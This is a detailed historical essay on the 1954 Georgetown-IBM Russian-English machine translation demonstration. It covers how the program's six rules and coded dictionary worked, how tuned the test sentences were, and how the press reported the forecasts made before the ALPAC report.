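# The 1954 Georgetown-IBM machine translation demonstration and the promises made before the ALPAC report

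## Why American agencies wanted Russian translated by machine

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. IBM and Georgetown University had prepared the program together, and this was the first time the public had been shown a computer translating. Newspapers put the demonstration on their front pages the next day. Half a century later, John Hutchins wrote in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that it was probably the most influential publicity the field had ever had.

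Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language to another by computer. In the 1950s people usually called it "mechanical translation". Many early researchers expected a person to do part of the work. In pre-editing, a person prepares the source text for the machine, for example by adding marks that show a word's grammatical role. In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's translation before anyone uses it. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed both in 1950 because, according to Hutchins (1997) in *Looking back to 1952*, people then thought a machine could only replace words one for one and a person would have to do the rest.

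Researchers never agreed on how much human help a translation could have and still count as machine translation. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the demonstration, defined the term in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957) as the transference of meaning between two sets of signs by an electronic computer. His definition did not mention editing. Peter Sheridan, who programmed the demonstration for IBM, described the Georgetown method as needing neither pre-editing nor post-editing (Sheridan 1955). ALPAC, the committee that evaluated the field for its government sponsors, counted as machine translation only useful text that a machine had produced "without recourse to human translation or editing" (*Language and Machines*, National Academy of Sciences, 1966).

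### Weaver's letter and memorandum

The suggestion to translate by machine came from Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. In March 1947, prompted by the amount of translation that UNESCO faced, he wrote to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener about the idea. The two disagreed at once (Weaver and Wiener, 1947). Weaver would have accepted a machine that translated only scientific texts, even into clumsy English, so long as a reader could follow the result. He also compared the task to code-breaking. When he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself that it was "really written in English" and that someone had coded it in strange symbols.

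Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical translation scheme to look hopeful. Basic English, a simplified English with a very small vocabulary, gave him only limited encouragement, because it manages with few words by giving words like "get" far more meanings than they usually have. Weaver replied that if every two-word combination of 2,000 words (such as "get up" or "get over") counted as a single word, the vocabulary would come to four million, which he did not think was a formidable number for a modern computer.

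Wiener's refusal discouraged Weaver, but two years later he made the case at length in *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum for a selected group of linguists, engineers and philosophers. Near the start, he tells a story from the war. A mathematician who knew Turkish wrote a message of about a hundred words, replaced the special Turkish letters with plain ones and enciphered the result as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and didn't know the message was in Turkish, came back the next day with a string of letters and thought he had failed. With word breaks and some mild correction, it was the original message. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used letter frequencies and similar patterns, and that these must hold, at least roughly, across all languages.

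Weaver's comparison of translation to code-breaking has a gap. The colleague deciphered a Turkish text but still could not read it, because undoing a cipher restores the original language without translating it into English. Code-breaking was only one of the four approaches Weaver proposed, though.

Weaver began by explaining why context matters. Someone who reads a page through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless, but the meaning becomes plain if the hole is widened to show enough words on either side. He called this number N and asked how small it could be in practice, supposing that it might be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject. He then cited a 1943 theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about what a suitably built machine can deduce from a finite set of premises, which he took to mean that translation was formally solvable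 insofar as language is logical. He drew a statistical standard from Claude Shannon's code-breaking work at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He thought "perfect" translation was "almost surely unattainable", but that a translation with some stated percentage of error was within reach. His preferred approach was to look for a structure common to all languages. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting to one another from separate towers, who could talk easily if they went down to the basement that the towers share.

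Weaver was pessimistic about literary translation, but he hoped a machine could produce useful, if inelegant, translations of large volumes of technical writing, where words have fewer meanings. He set no date, whereas Dostert spoke in 1954 of three to five years.

### What existed by June 1952

The memorandum prompted work at the University of Washington, UCLA and MIT. In 1951 MIT appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he held the first conference on the subject there from 17 to 20 June 1952, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Hutchins (1992), in *The first MT conference, 1952*, counts eighteen participants.

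None of them had a translation program running on a computer. The closest was an automatic dictionary that Andrew Booth and Richard Richens had worked out in Britain. Their procedure looked for the whole word first. If it found no match, it dropped the last letter and tried again until what remained was in the dictionary. It then looked up the dropped letters in a separate list of endings, so "running" would give "run" and a note on how the ending changes it. This produced a word-for-word translation in the original word order, with alternatives wherever a word had several meanings. Some of the linguists at MIT said in private that they could not understand the samples.

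Reifler reported in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation* that Booth and Richens had programmed these trials on a computer in London. The IBM engineer A. C. Reynolds had the same impression in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* (1954). Both men had attended the conference, but Hutchins found that the scheme had only ever run on punched-card equipment.

The remaining work was done on paper. Victor Oswald of UCLA had collected the technical nouns from nearly a hundred German articles on brain surgery. After four articles, his list covered an average of 80 per cent of the technical nouns in each new one, which suggested that a machine might be able to translate texts in a narrow field with a small dictionary. His colleague William Bull doubted that this would work more widely. He said that few fields were probably narrow enough, and that the rare, unpredictable words often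 carry the critical meaning. In a trial published later that year, James Perry of MIT imitated a machine by hand. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he put each word of Russian scientific sentences on its own piece of paper and had a writer work from the shuffled papers, without the context.

Even so, the mood was good. Reynolds noticed that the engineers, the linguists, and the psychologists and philosophers each described the difficulties in their own subject but thought adequate translations were near if the other two groups did their work.

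The conference also produced a plan for a demonstration machine. Reifler wrote in July 1952 that the engineers expected to have "pilot machines" with small vocabularies within a few years. He said their purpose would be to convince the public and possible funders that machine translation was feasible. Dostert urged building one early. Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense told the closing session that his department would be prepared to pay if it received a concrete proposal for a translation and a demonstration. Reifler wanted the pilot to translate from Chinese, because he thought its regular grammar would be far easier for a machine, but he conceded that certain government agencies might more readily fund work on Russian.

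### How much Russian went untranslated

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) names the CIA as the first interested agency. In 1951, before the MIT conference, CIA scientists discussed an automatic indexing and translating machine with Perry. The committee also says that CIA representatives attended the conference, although Reifler's list of participants includes nobody from the agency. Over the next two years or so, the CIA reviewed proposals from MIT, Georgetown and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation. By 1954 it had decided to seek a usable product early, even if its translations were far from perfect, and to leave better results to longer-range research.

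The CIA's argument was about volume. In testimony to the House committee in 1960, it estimated the available Soviet scientific and technical literature at about 780 million words a year. About 53 million words of Russian scientific literature were being translated into English, a little under 7 per cent, and the CIA accounted for over 9 million of them. Its witness said that a human translator averaged no more than 2,600 words a day, while a computer could produce between 3,000 and 50,000 an hour. He expected a machine and a post-editor together to produce more than a translator working alone. He also hoped that machine translation would be more consistent in quality than contract translators' work, and that it would provide cheap translations of American publications to sell in poorer countries, where the Soviet bloc had little competition. The Air Force complained of a lag of five to eight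 months before it could use foreign literature.

A few years later ALPAC studied the same question for the National Academy of Sciences and found no shortage of translators into English. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington for full-time or part-time work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, which translated for the government, had 4,000 translators under contract and used only some 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC also wrote to 45 information offices, mostly in government, that had earlier complained of a lack of translators. Twenty-five replied. Nine said clearly that the lack had limited their work, but seven of those nine blamed a shortage of authorised posts, which is a budget problem and not a reason to build a machine. The committee also had not met any intelligence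 organisation that was asking for more money for human translation.

These findings do not contradict the CIA's figures, because the two sides counted different things. The CIA compared what Americans translated with what the Soviet Union printed. ALPAC compared the translators available with the translations readers requested, and it denied that all the technical literature was worth translating. It cited a 1962 trial in which referees for American journals read articles from translated Soviet journals. They would have accepted 31 per cent of the articles from a physiology journal and 23 per cent from a biophysics journal, but 76 per cent from a cancer journal. By ALPAC's standards, most of the 93 per cent that the CIA counted as untranslated was not a backlog.

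Even a study made for IBM, which the House Committee on Science and Astronautics printed to show the need for machines, estimated that the intelligence agencies needed translations of only 0.6 per cent of Soviet publications. But it also estimated that they were getting just 15 per cent of what they needed, and it attributed the low figure for their needs to the cost and scarcity of human translation. ALPAC's count is weak on this point because people may not ask for translations they do not expect to get.

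Dostert had said something similar in 1952. According to Reynolds, he told the conference that there was no shortage of human translators outside specialised scientific fields, apparently because the workload adjusted to their number. He thought a machine could help with the mass of specialised material that nobody was translating. ALPAC partly answered this, having heard that intelligence analysts would have no time to read more translations. Its own figures, however, come from the early and middle 1960s, after the National Science Foundation had supported translated journals for twelve years, so they are not evidence that translators were plentiful in 1952. The 780 million words are enough to explain why a machine appealed to the agencies, but neither side measured how much of that Russian anyone would have used.

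### Dostert, IBM and the agreement of 1953

Dostert was invited to MIT because of his work with interpreters. He was a Frenchman who had studied at Georgetown and was professor of French there by 1939, when France called him up (R. Ross Macdonald, 1967). During the war he was Eisenhower's personal interpreter and worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA. In October 1945 the organisers of the Nuremberg war crimes trial asked him to set up its interpreting. He chose simultaneous interpretation. Many people expected this to fail, but it was a major success, and the United Nations then asked him for a similar system. IBM donated the equipment for both. Dostert had been a friend of Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, since the 1930s. In 1949 he founded the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown, mainly to train linguists for government service.

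Dostert went to the conference a sceptic. Ornstein (1955) writes in *Mechanical Translation* that Dostert had prepared a talk full of grave doubts and destroyed it on the way there. Reynolds, writing just after the conference, says instead that Dostert confessed his scepticism in his opening talk and came round later in the week. Either way, he left impatient with theory and wanted an actual experiment, "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications", as he put it in a later account quoted by Hutchins.

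Early in 1953 Dostert asked linguists and engineers whether machine translation was feasible. They said it was, and he took the idea to Watson, who authorised a trial with a glossary of 250 Russian words. Dostert jointly led the project with Cuthbert Hurd, the head of IBM's Applied Science Department. Dostert picked Paul Garvin, a theoretical linguist at his institute who had studied in Prague and knew Russian well, for the linguistic work. IBM supplied Sheridan, a mathematician, to write the program for its new 701 computer.

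They chose Russian because it was strategically important and few Americans could read it. According to Ornstein, they also chose it because Russian words change their endings a great deal, and the Georgetown linguists thought they could learn something about other difficult languages from a machine that could handle those changes. Garvin (1967) later described the research purpose as a test of feasibility, with translation rules as simple as he could make them while keeping them realistic. Since the MIT conference, Dostert had also wanted to use a machine to persuade the world.

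Neil Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, credited the result to a year and a half of cooperative effort. For a January 1954 demonstration, that effort would have begun shortly after the MIT conference, but Garvin and Sheridan had at most a year after Watson's agreement.

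## How the program translated its sentences

Sheridan had spent about six months getting the IBM 701 to take in Russian and produce English, according to the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954). IBM had developed the 701 for military work. Ornstein reported that its eleven units covered about the area of a tennis court and that it cost about $500,000. The machine worked sixteen hours a day on nuclear physics, rocket trajectories and weather forecasting, and IBM interrupted this work to run the translations, according to the company's press release, *701 Translator* (1954).

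The 701 stored information in units of 36 binary digits, called machine words, each with room for five letters. Sheridan (1955) describes the two kinds of storage he used in *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701*. A bank of cathode ray tubes held 2,048 machine words, and the computer could reach any of them in about 12 millionths of a second. Four magnetic drums held another 2,048 each, but the computer needed about 40 thousandths of a second to find the start of a block on them. Sheridan stored the program of some 2,400 instructions in the tubes and the dictionary on the drums.

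By Macdonald's figures, the dictionary's 250 entries filled 6,000 machine words, nearly three-quarters of the drum space. Sheridan said in February 1954 that the 701 could take about 500 entries and that further work would need another machine. Hurd told the New York Times that the memory could store roughly a million five-letter words, according to the newspaper report reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM Demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994). Hurd was presumably counting magnetic tape, because the drums and tubes together held only about 12,000 such words.

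### From punched card to printed English

The operator, who knew no Russian, typed each sentence in Roman letters on a keyboard that punched it into a card. The 701 read the card, converted the letters to binary code and looked up the words one at a time.

An index showed where on the drums the words beginning with each letter of the alphabet started. From there the program compared the Russian word with each dictionary entry in turn, letter by letter. If an entry matched the whole word, the search ended. If an entry matched only as a stem, the program recorded its location and kept searching for a longer stem. It then looked for the remaining letters among the endings. For example, it found "polyityichyeskyix" (political) as the stem "polyityichyesk-" and the ending "-yix". Garvin split a word only where a rule needed the ending, and he entered all the verbs whole.

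The look-up depended on every word of the sentence being in the dictionary, either whole or in two parts. Dostert told the Times that the machine stopped and rang a bell if it came to a misprint.

After the program had copied the English equivalents and rule codes for the whole sentence into fast storage, it worked through the codes from left to right and printed the result. A sentence took six or seven seconds. IBM also advertised a "breakneck speed of two and a half lines per second", but that was the printer's rated speed of 150 lines a minute.

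### The codes and the six rules

Each dictionary entry consisted of a Russian word, stem or ending, one or two English equivalents, and up to three rule codes. The first code determined which rule the program applied when it reached that entry. The other two served only as clues for the rules that neighbouring entries called.

*The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (Garvin, 1967) explains the program's numeric codes. A first digit of 1 marks an entry that needs a decision, and a 2 marks a clue. The second digit is the rule number. On some clues, a third digit gives the equivalent to choose. For example, 141 calls rule 4, which looks for either 241 (take the first English equivalent) or 242 (take the second).

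| Rule | Called by | What the program looks for | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 21 on the word before | Takes the first equivalent. If it finds 21, it swaps the two words |
| 2 | 121 | 221 or 222 on the next word or, for a stem, on its own ending | Takes the first equivalent for 221, the second for 222 |
| 3 | 131 | 23 on the word before (for an ending, the word before the one it belongs to) | If it finds 23, takes the second equivalent and keeps the order. If not, takes the first and moves it one place to the left |
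| 4 | 141 | 241 or 242 on the word before | Takes the first equivalent for 241, the second for 242 |
| 5 | 151 | 25 on the next word | Takes the second equivalent if it finds 25, otherwise the first |
| 6 | asterisks | Nothing | Takes the first equivalent and leaves it in place |

The program left out a Russian word by choosing its second English equivalent, which was a blank. It added a word when the dictionary gave a two-word English equivalent for a single Russian word. IBM said that the rules also covered leaving out and adding words, but no rule did either directly.

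IBM's example of rule 1 was "gyeneral mayor", the Russian for major general. "Gyeneral" carries the code 21 and "mayor" carries 110. When the program reaches "mayor", the 110 makes it check the word before. It finds the 21 and prints the two translations in reverse order, as "major general". (The press release wrongly describes the instruction as reversing the two words that follow the 21.) The same codes also reverse word order in ordinary sentences. In "Tol pryigotovlyayut yiz uglya", "tol" (TNT) comes before the verb. "Tol" carries 21 and the verb carries 110, so the English begins "They prepare TNT".

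The second example begins the sentence that the newspapers liked best, and it uses a real feature of Russian. The words for angle and coal differ in the nominative only by a soft final consonant, but in the genitive, the case that usually corresponds to English "of", angle is "ugla" and coal is "uglya". The dictionary has a single stem for both, "ugl-", with "coal" as its first equivalent and "angle" as its second. For "vyelyichyina ugla" the program goes through these steps:

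1. "Vyelyichyina" carries asterisks, which call rule 6. The program takes its only equivalent, "magnitude", and leaves it in place.
2. "Ugl-" carries 121, which calls rule 2. The program checks the ending, "-a", finds 222 and takes the second equivalent, "angle". The ending "-ya" carries 221 and would have given "coal".
3. "-a" carries 131, which calls rule 3. The word before, "vyelyichyina", has no 23, so the program takes the first equivalent of the ending, "of", and moves it in front of "angle".

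The result is "magnitude of angle". The phrase "k radyiusu" appears later in the sentence. The preposition "k" means "to", and the ending "-u" could also mean "to". Because "k" has the code 23, the program gives the ending its second equivalent, a blank, and prints "to radius".

Garvin later explained that translating a case ending properly means deciding whether English needs a preposition and, if so, which one. The 1954 program decided only whether one was needed. Garvin had given each ending a single preposition, the one that seemed to him the most frequent.

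### A verb that depended on its neighbour

The verb "yavlyayetsya" is a harder case because it can mean "appears", "is" or "represents", among other things. Hutchins uses it to show the weakness of the coding. Garvin gave it two equivalents, "appears" and "constitutes", and the code 141, which makes the program check the code of the preceding word. "Vladyimyir" has code 241, which selects "appears", so one sentence came out as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The words for "law" and "understanding" have code 242, which selects "constitutes", so penal law "constitutes an important section of legislation".

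Garvin coded the name Vladimir to produce "appears" because the only listed sentence with both the name and this verb needed that translation, not because of anything in the name itself. His coding of the sentence on oxygen compounds is stranger. The subject of its translation, "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", is "science". But rule 4 checks only the word next to the verb, which is "compounds", so Garvin put the deciding code, 242, on that word. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

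The codes can also be used to predict the output for a sentence that nobody is known to have tried, "Vladyimyir yavlyayetsya dyiryektorom", which means "Vladimir is the director". If someone had added a stem for "director" with one equivalent and only asterisks for codes, the 241 on "Vladyimyir" would have selected "appears". The ending "-om" could mean "by", but it would have become a blank because the verb carries a 23. By inference, the machine would have printed "Vladimir appears director". Changing Vladimir's code to 242 would not help, because it would produce "Vladimir constitutes director" and change the translation of the original sentence to "Vladimir constitutes for work late in the morning".

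In these sentences, the words after the verb determine its meaning. Where "yavlyayetsya" means "constitutes", the next word is in the instrumental case, and where it means "appears", a prepositional phrase follows. Rule 2, which checks the text after a word, might have worked here, but Garvin coded the verb for rule 4.

He had better grounds with "stroyatsya", the only other verb in the listed sentences with two really different meanings. It means "are constructed" when the subject is roads or houses and "line up" when the subject is troops. The subject's meaning therefore does matter, and here the subject is the word before the verb.

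Garvin attempted only one idiom, "ugol myesta tsyelyi", which literally means "angle of place of target" but which the program had to print as "angle of site". He gave the stem for "target" a blank as its second equivalent and put the code 23 on the stem for "place" to select that blank. But every preposition in the part of the dictionary he published also carries a 23, so "yiz tsyelyi" ("out of the target") would have come out as "out of".

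### What the sentences contained

No complete list of the sentences survives. Garvin published 49 in Russian, and Hutchins worked out their English from the published codes and dictionary entries. He added 11 that ALPAC printed in English and the 12 that appeared in the press. Many of these are variants of one another, and after allowing for that, he counted 61, which fits IBM's "more than sixty".

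Sheridan wrote in his article that the computer translated two hundred sentences at the demonstration. The Globe and Mail reported a month after the event that the machine had "eventually" translated that many, so that figure probably includes other runs. The surviving part of the dictionary also contains words that appear in none of the known sentences, such as "gun", "officer" and "attack", which suggests that Garvin had written or planned more sentences than he published.

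IBM described the material as statements about politics, law, mathematics, chemistry, metallurgy, communications and military affairs. All of these fields appear, but 27 of Garvin's 49 sentences and ten of ALPAC's eleven are about chemistry or industrial materials, and they repeat a few patterns. In some, starch or alcohol is produced out of potatoes, and in others, iron or copper is obtained out of ore. Thirty-three of Garvin's sentences use a form of prepare, obtain, produce or determine.

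The sentences lacked many features of ordinary Russian. Michael Zarechnak, a member of the Georgetown group, later pointed out that they included no negatives, no questions, and no coordinate or subordinate clauses. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. According to Garvin, the program could look only one item to the left or right, choose between no more than two English equivalents, and swap only neighbouring items.

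Russian has no articles, so a translator into English has to decide where to put "the" and "a". The program mostly omitted them, as in "magnitude of angle". When it did print one, the article was part of a dictionary entry. One stem had "the market" as its only English equivalent, and another word had two equivalents, "quality" and "the quality". Garvin did find one general pattern. English often needs "the" before a noun followed by "of", and rule 5 could detect that in a few cases by looking for a genitive.

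### Whether the demonstration was rigged

The computer did run a translation program. Christine Montgomery, who later wrote a memoir of Garvin and his colleagues, defended the experiment on these grounds, writing that "the program ran, the translation was generated according to the program" (quoted in Hutchins). Sheridan's article supports her account and describes the storage, the look-up and the rules in detail.

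The rules also worked without a computer. Before Sheridan received them, Dostert and Garvin gave Russian sentences and a set of cards to people in Washington who knew no Russian. The participants looked up each word, followed the instructions on the cards and produced the correct English in about five minutes. Garvin concluded that the run on the 701 was an interesting exercise in programming but "showed nothing about translation" that the written rules did not already contain.

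The program assembled the phrase "magnitude of angle" from parts, which Hutchins traces through the dictionary item by item in his article. The phrase comes from a sentence that was not about chemistry. Other researchers suspected that the sentences had been stored whole in the computer's memory, and Hutchins goes too far in accepting this for all the sentences that were not about chemistry.

A stronger criticism of the dictionary is that Garvin fitted some of its entries to the test sentences. He admitted that where the right choice needed a rule he had not written, he "arbitrarily placed" a suitable translation in the glossary. Dostert had conceded in 1957 that a number of the operations were ad hoc. The program did choose between "appears" and "constitutes", but Garvin set up that choice already knowing which translation the test sentences needed.

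Garvin maintained that the method could be extended to new sentences. He wrote that the program could translate any sentence within its narrow limits if the words were in the dictionary, and that new words were easy to add if the existing codes suited them. Sentences could also be long, because the rules could handle one similar construction after another.

Hutchins accepts the claim about new sentences only for chemistry, and only for sentences built like the samples. The codes support this. "Byenzyin dobivayetsya yiz uglya" (gasoline is obtained from coal) is not among the known sentences, but all its words appear in them. The rules should translate it correctly as "Gasoline is obtained out of coal". (Garvin's published dictionary has "out of" where the newspapers printed "from", and Hutchins thinks it may be a later version.) The general sentences had no such shared pattern. As the director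 example shows, a new sentence about Vladimir could fail even if every word was in the dictionary.

Adding codes would soon have run into another limit, because each entry had room for only one three-digit clue. The word for "work" carries 222 so that the preposition before it becomes "for", so it could not also carry 241 or 242 to settle the meaning of a verb after it. Garvin had assumed that later rules could handle what the first six left out without invalidating them, and Dostert guessed that about a hundred rules would be enough. But Georgetown's later project gave up this coding.

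IBM was open about how small the experiment was. Its press release gave the size of the dictionary and the number of rules, and said the computer could only follow instructions that people had prepared. Macdonald wrote that the sentences stayed within the vocabulary and constructions the designers had planned for. But the press release also said the Georgetown linguists had worked out "foolproof means" of telling in advance how to translate a word with more than one meaning. That was false, and readers could not have learned from the release that some of the codes fitted only the demonstration sentences.

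## What was promised and how the newspapers reported it

Dostert's best-known forecast comes from the same press release. He told the scientists and officials at IBM that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". By functional areas he probably meant technical fields, because he expected to start with a separate dictionary for each field and to reach everyday language later. He did not say how good the translations would be, how much text a machine would handle or whether a person would have to correct the results. He also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get an English one out.

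Reporters recorded further forecasts that IBM had left out of the release. On 8 January, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) appeared on the front page of the New York Times, and *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954) appeared on the front page of the New York Herald Tribune. The Christian Science Monitor covered the event in *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954), and Newsweek followed a week later with *The Bilingual Machine* (1954).

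| Speaker | Forecast | Time limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert | Translation in "important functional areas of several languages" | Five, perhaps three years | IBM |
| Dostert | About 100 rules will be enough | None | IBM, Ubell, Macdonald |
| Dostert | Machines that read printed Russian, so that nobody has to punch cards | Possibly three to five years | Ubell, Newsweek |
| Hurd | An IBM machine designed for translation | Three to five years | Plumb |
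| Sheridan | A machine that translates a whole Russian book | Three to five years, if work started at once | Globe and Mail |
| Nobody named | Machines that translate all languages | "Within a few years" | Ubell, Kenny |

The estimate of 100 rules exists in three versions, which are not the same claim. IBM gave it as the number needed for scientific and technical literature in general. Ubell reported it as the number for 20,000 words, and Macdonald as the number for any Russian sentence. (Hutchins thought that Dostert gave the estimate only in answer to reporters' questions, but the hundred rules are in the press release. Only the 20,000 words are missing.)

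Ubell's version assumes that the dictionary would grow much faster than the list of rules. The demonstration used six rules for 250 entries, or one rule for about every 42 entries, while 100 rules for 20,000 words would be one for every 200. That is possible if the existing rules cover most new words. But IBM said the linguists had picked these six because they had a broader effect than any others they had studied, so each added rule would probably have a narrower effect. None of the reports includes a calculation behind the figure, and Hutchins says it is not known how confident Dostert was in it.

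Hurd's forecast depended on the linguists. He told the Times that IBM would now design a translating machine, which should be ready by the time the Georgetown group expected to finish its own part. By October 1955, Ornstein could report only that IBM was "considering" such a machine and first needed more instructions and specifications from Georgetown. Two months later, Schweisheimer (1955), in *Language Translation by Electronic Computer*, still told British engineers that IBM "will now design" one and that it would be ready within three to five years. Canadian Machinery and Manufacturing News (1954) had printed the same forecast in the same words nineteen months earlier.

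Sheridan went further than Dostert. In February 1954 he told the United Press that scientists could perfect a machine to translate whole Russian books in three to five years, and that it might also be able to pick out only the interesting parts of foreign publications. He said it was classified whether IBM was working on such a machine.

### What the reporters added

Plumb wrote, without naming a source, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store or the number of languages it could translate. The next day, *Language Machine Demonstration* (1954) in The Times of London reported that there was "said to be no practical limit" to either. *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, suggested that an improved machine could cover every dictionary.

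Plumb's article gave Hurd's figure for the storage limit, roughly a million five-letter words. Plumb compared this with the 600,000 entries in the largest Webster's dictionary, as if each entry needed one word of storage. In the demonstration, 250 entries took up 6,000 machine words, or 24 each. At that rate, a million words of storage would hold about 42,000 entries, enough for Dostert's 20,000 words but far fewer than Webster's 600,000.

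Ubell predicted that the machine would eventually translate from Russian a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework, using the context to choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins did not find this prediction in any other newspaper and thinks Ubell made it up. It is also a poor example, because the double meanings are in the English words. Russian has different words for an airfield apron and a kitchen apron, so a machine translating from Russian would not have to choose between the two meanings.

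The forecast about all languages is harder to attribute. Kenny wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be translating every language "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. Ubell attributed much the same hope to the scientists. Neither named a speaker, but since two reporters from different papers reported it, someone at the demonstration probably said something similar. The forecast goes well beyond the "several languages" in Dostert's prepared statement. In March, the Financial Times' *The Electronic Translator* (1954) reported a hope, again without saying whose, that a multilingual translator for business people and scientists would "really have arrived" by 1958.

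### Which limits the papers kept

IBM called the result "an unqualified success" but further down gave its limits of 250 words and six rules, along with Dostert's warning about books. Near the end, it rated the demonstration "only as a scientific sample" and quoted Dostert's description of it as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. It also said that even a small segment of two languages had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Since Sheridan's program had about 2,400 instructions, the missile simulation would have had fewer than a thousand.

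Some publications rewrote the release and others printed it. Gabbett's *'Robot Brain' Translates Russian into King's English* (1954) turned it into a Washington Times Herald feature about a local professor and his "incredible robot". The Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) and the Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954) repeat the release almost word for word. The trade magazines Chemical and Engineering News, in *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), and Chemical Week, in *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954), wrote shorter versions for chemists.

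| Publication | 250 words | Six rules | No books yet | "Kitty Hawk" | Missile comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Plumb) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York Herald Tribune (Ubell) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Washington Times Herald (Gabbett) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Los Angeles Times | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Times | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Christian Science Monitor (Kenny) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
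| Jamestown Post-Journal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newsweek | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chemical and Engineering News | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chemical Week | No | No | No | No | No |
| Financial Times | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Journal of the Franklin Institute (*Electronic Translation*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the reports emphasised the 250-word vocabulary. Hutchins writes that all of them emphasised the experiment's limits, in particular the 250 words and six rules, but Chemical Week mentioned neither figure and told chemists that the importance of the event for research "cannot be overestimated". Chemical and Engineering News called the machine experimental, but falsely announced under its headline that Russian scientific works "are being translated to English". The newsreels were more careful than either magazine. According to the scripts in Learning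 on Screen's *Flashes* (1954), they told cinema audiences that the machine was experimental, had a vocabulary of 250 words and could not translate a book.

The New York Times left out the warning about books, which mattered most to a reader judging how close a useful machine was. Despite his talk of robots, Gabbett printed the warning along with Dostert's full forecast.

Hardly anyone printed the missile comparison. It came near the end of a long release, which may explain some of the omissions; the Jamestown paper stopped just before it. Ornstein included it in 1955 but wrote that translation had needed "as many instructions" as the missile, rather than two and a half times as many. IBM presented the figure as a sign of the experiment's "tremendous significance", although a reader could fairly have concluded that language would be difficult.

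Dostert's phrase "Kitty Hawk" could also be read as either a caution or a promise, so a newspaper could repeat it without his caution. Macdonald used it as a caution, writing that 250 words and six structures were "simply" a Kitty Hawk flight. The New York Herald Tribune's editorial *Electronic Linguistics* (10 January 1954) gave the machine an "A" grade in grammar and compared a perfected version to Gutenberg's movable type. It mentioned the "Kitty Hawk stage" and added, "but look where the airplane has gone in fifty years!"

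IBM's release said that the computer had translated all the sentences "smoothly". Ubell, who was there, reported that it had two "nervous breakdowns", when random errors shut it down.

### Two speeds in one press release

IBM's release gave a speed of two and a half lines per second, which matches the printer's rated speed in *IBM 701* (1961), by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. At that speed, the printer could have printed at least fifteen lines in the six or seven seconds the computer took to translate one sentence.

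Gabbett and Chemical Week gave their readers the printer's speed as the speed of translation, and Kenny did much the same. Plumb wrote that the English appeared "almost simultaneously". Reporters who gave a time for a sentence came closer. Ubell and Newsweek both put the sentence about international understanding at nine seconds, and The Times and the Associated Press said ten. Newsweek added that scientists who knew the problem found the 701 "a disappointingly slow worker". (It blamed the sorting of punched cards, but Sheridan had already loaded the dictionary onto the magnetic drums.)

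### The doubters

The Christian Science Monitor had second thoughts within a week. In its 13 January editorial, *A Translating Machine*, it pointed out that 250 words were far fewer than the several hundred thousand in a language. It also wondered whether the translations would have "the stiffness of the starch" in one of the sample sentences. Still, it welcomed anything that might help English and Russian speakers understand each other, and it expected the world to go on needing linguists.

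Mario Pei, a linguist at Columbia University, responded to the Herald Tribune's Gutenberg editorial in a letter, *A Word on Languages* (Pei, 1954). He mocked the "paeans of praise" for a gadget that showed promise with "very, very simple sentences of half a dozen words" and asked whether any machine would ever translate Shakespeare into French. If people only wanted to order a beer in Singapore, he wrote, schools could teach them a constructed language such as Esperanto. Most of the demonstration's sentences were as simple as he said, but he did not discuss the technical literature that Dostert wanted to translate.

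According to Science News Letter's *Language Translation By Electronic "Brain"* (1954), many computer specialists thought that computer translation would have no practical value until a machine could read a printed page. Many also thought that machines would not replace human translators for a long time, because words have several meanings and sentence structure varies so much between languages. The magazine also reported that computer translations made sensible reading about 85 per cent of the time. It did not explain where the figure came from, and the figure cannot refer to the sentences the newspapers printed, because those were all intelligible.

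Macdonald ended his February article by writing that "a vast amount of work is still needed" to cover more languages and wider areas of each. The article also reported that Hurd and Dostert hoped scientists would receive foreign technical literature as it came off the presses, and that technical know-how would reach countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia in their own languages. It suggested that parts of the US government might want to carry the work forward.

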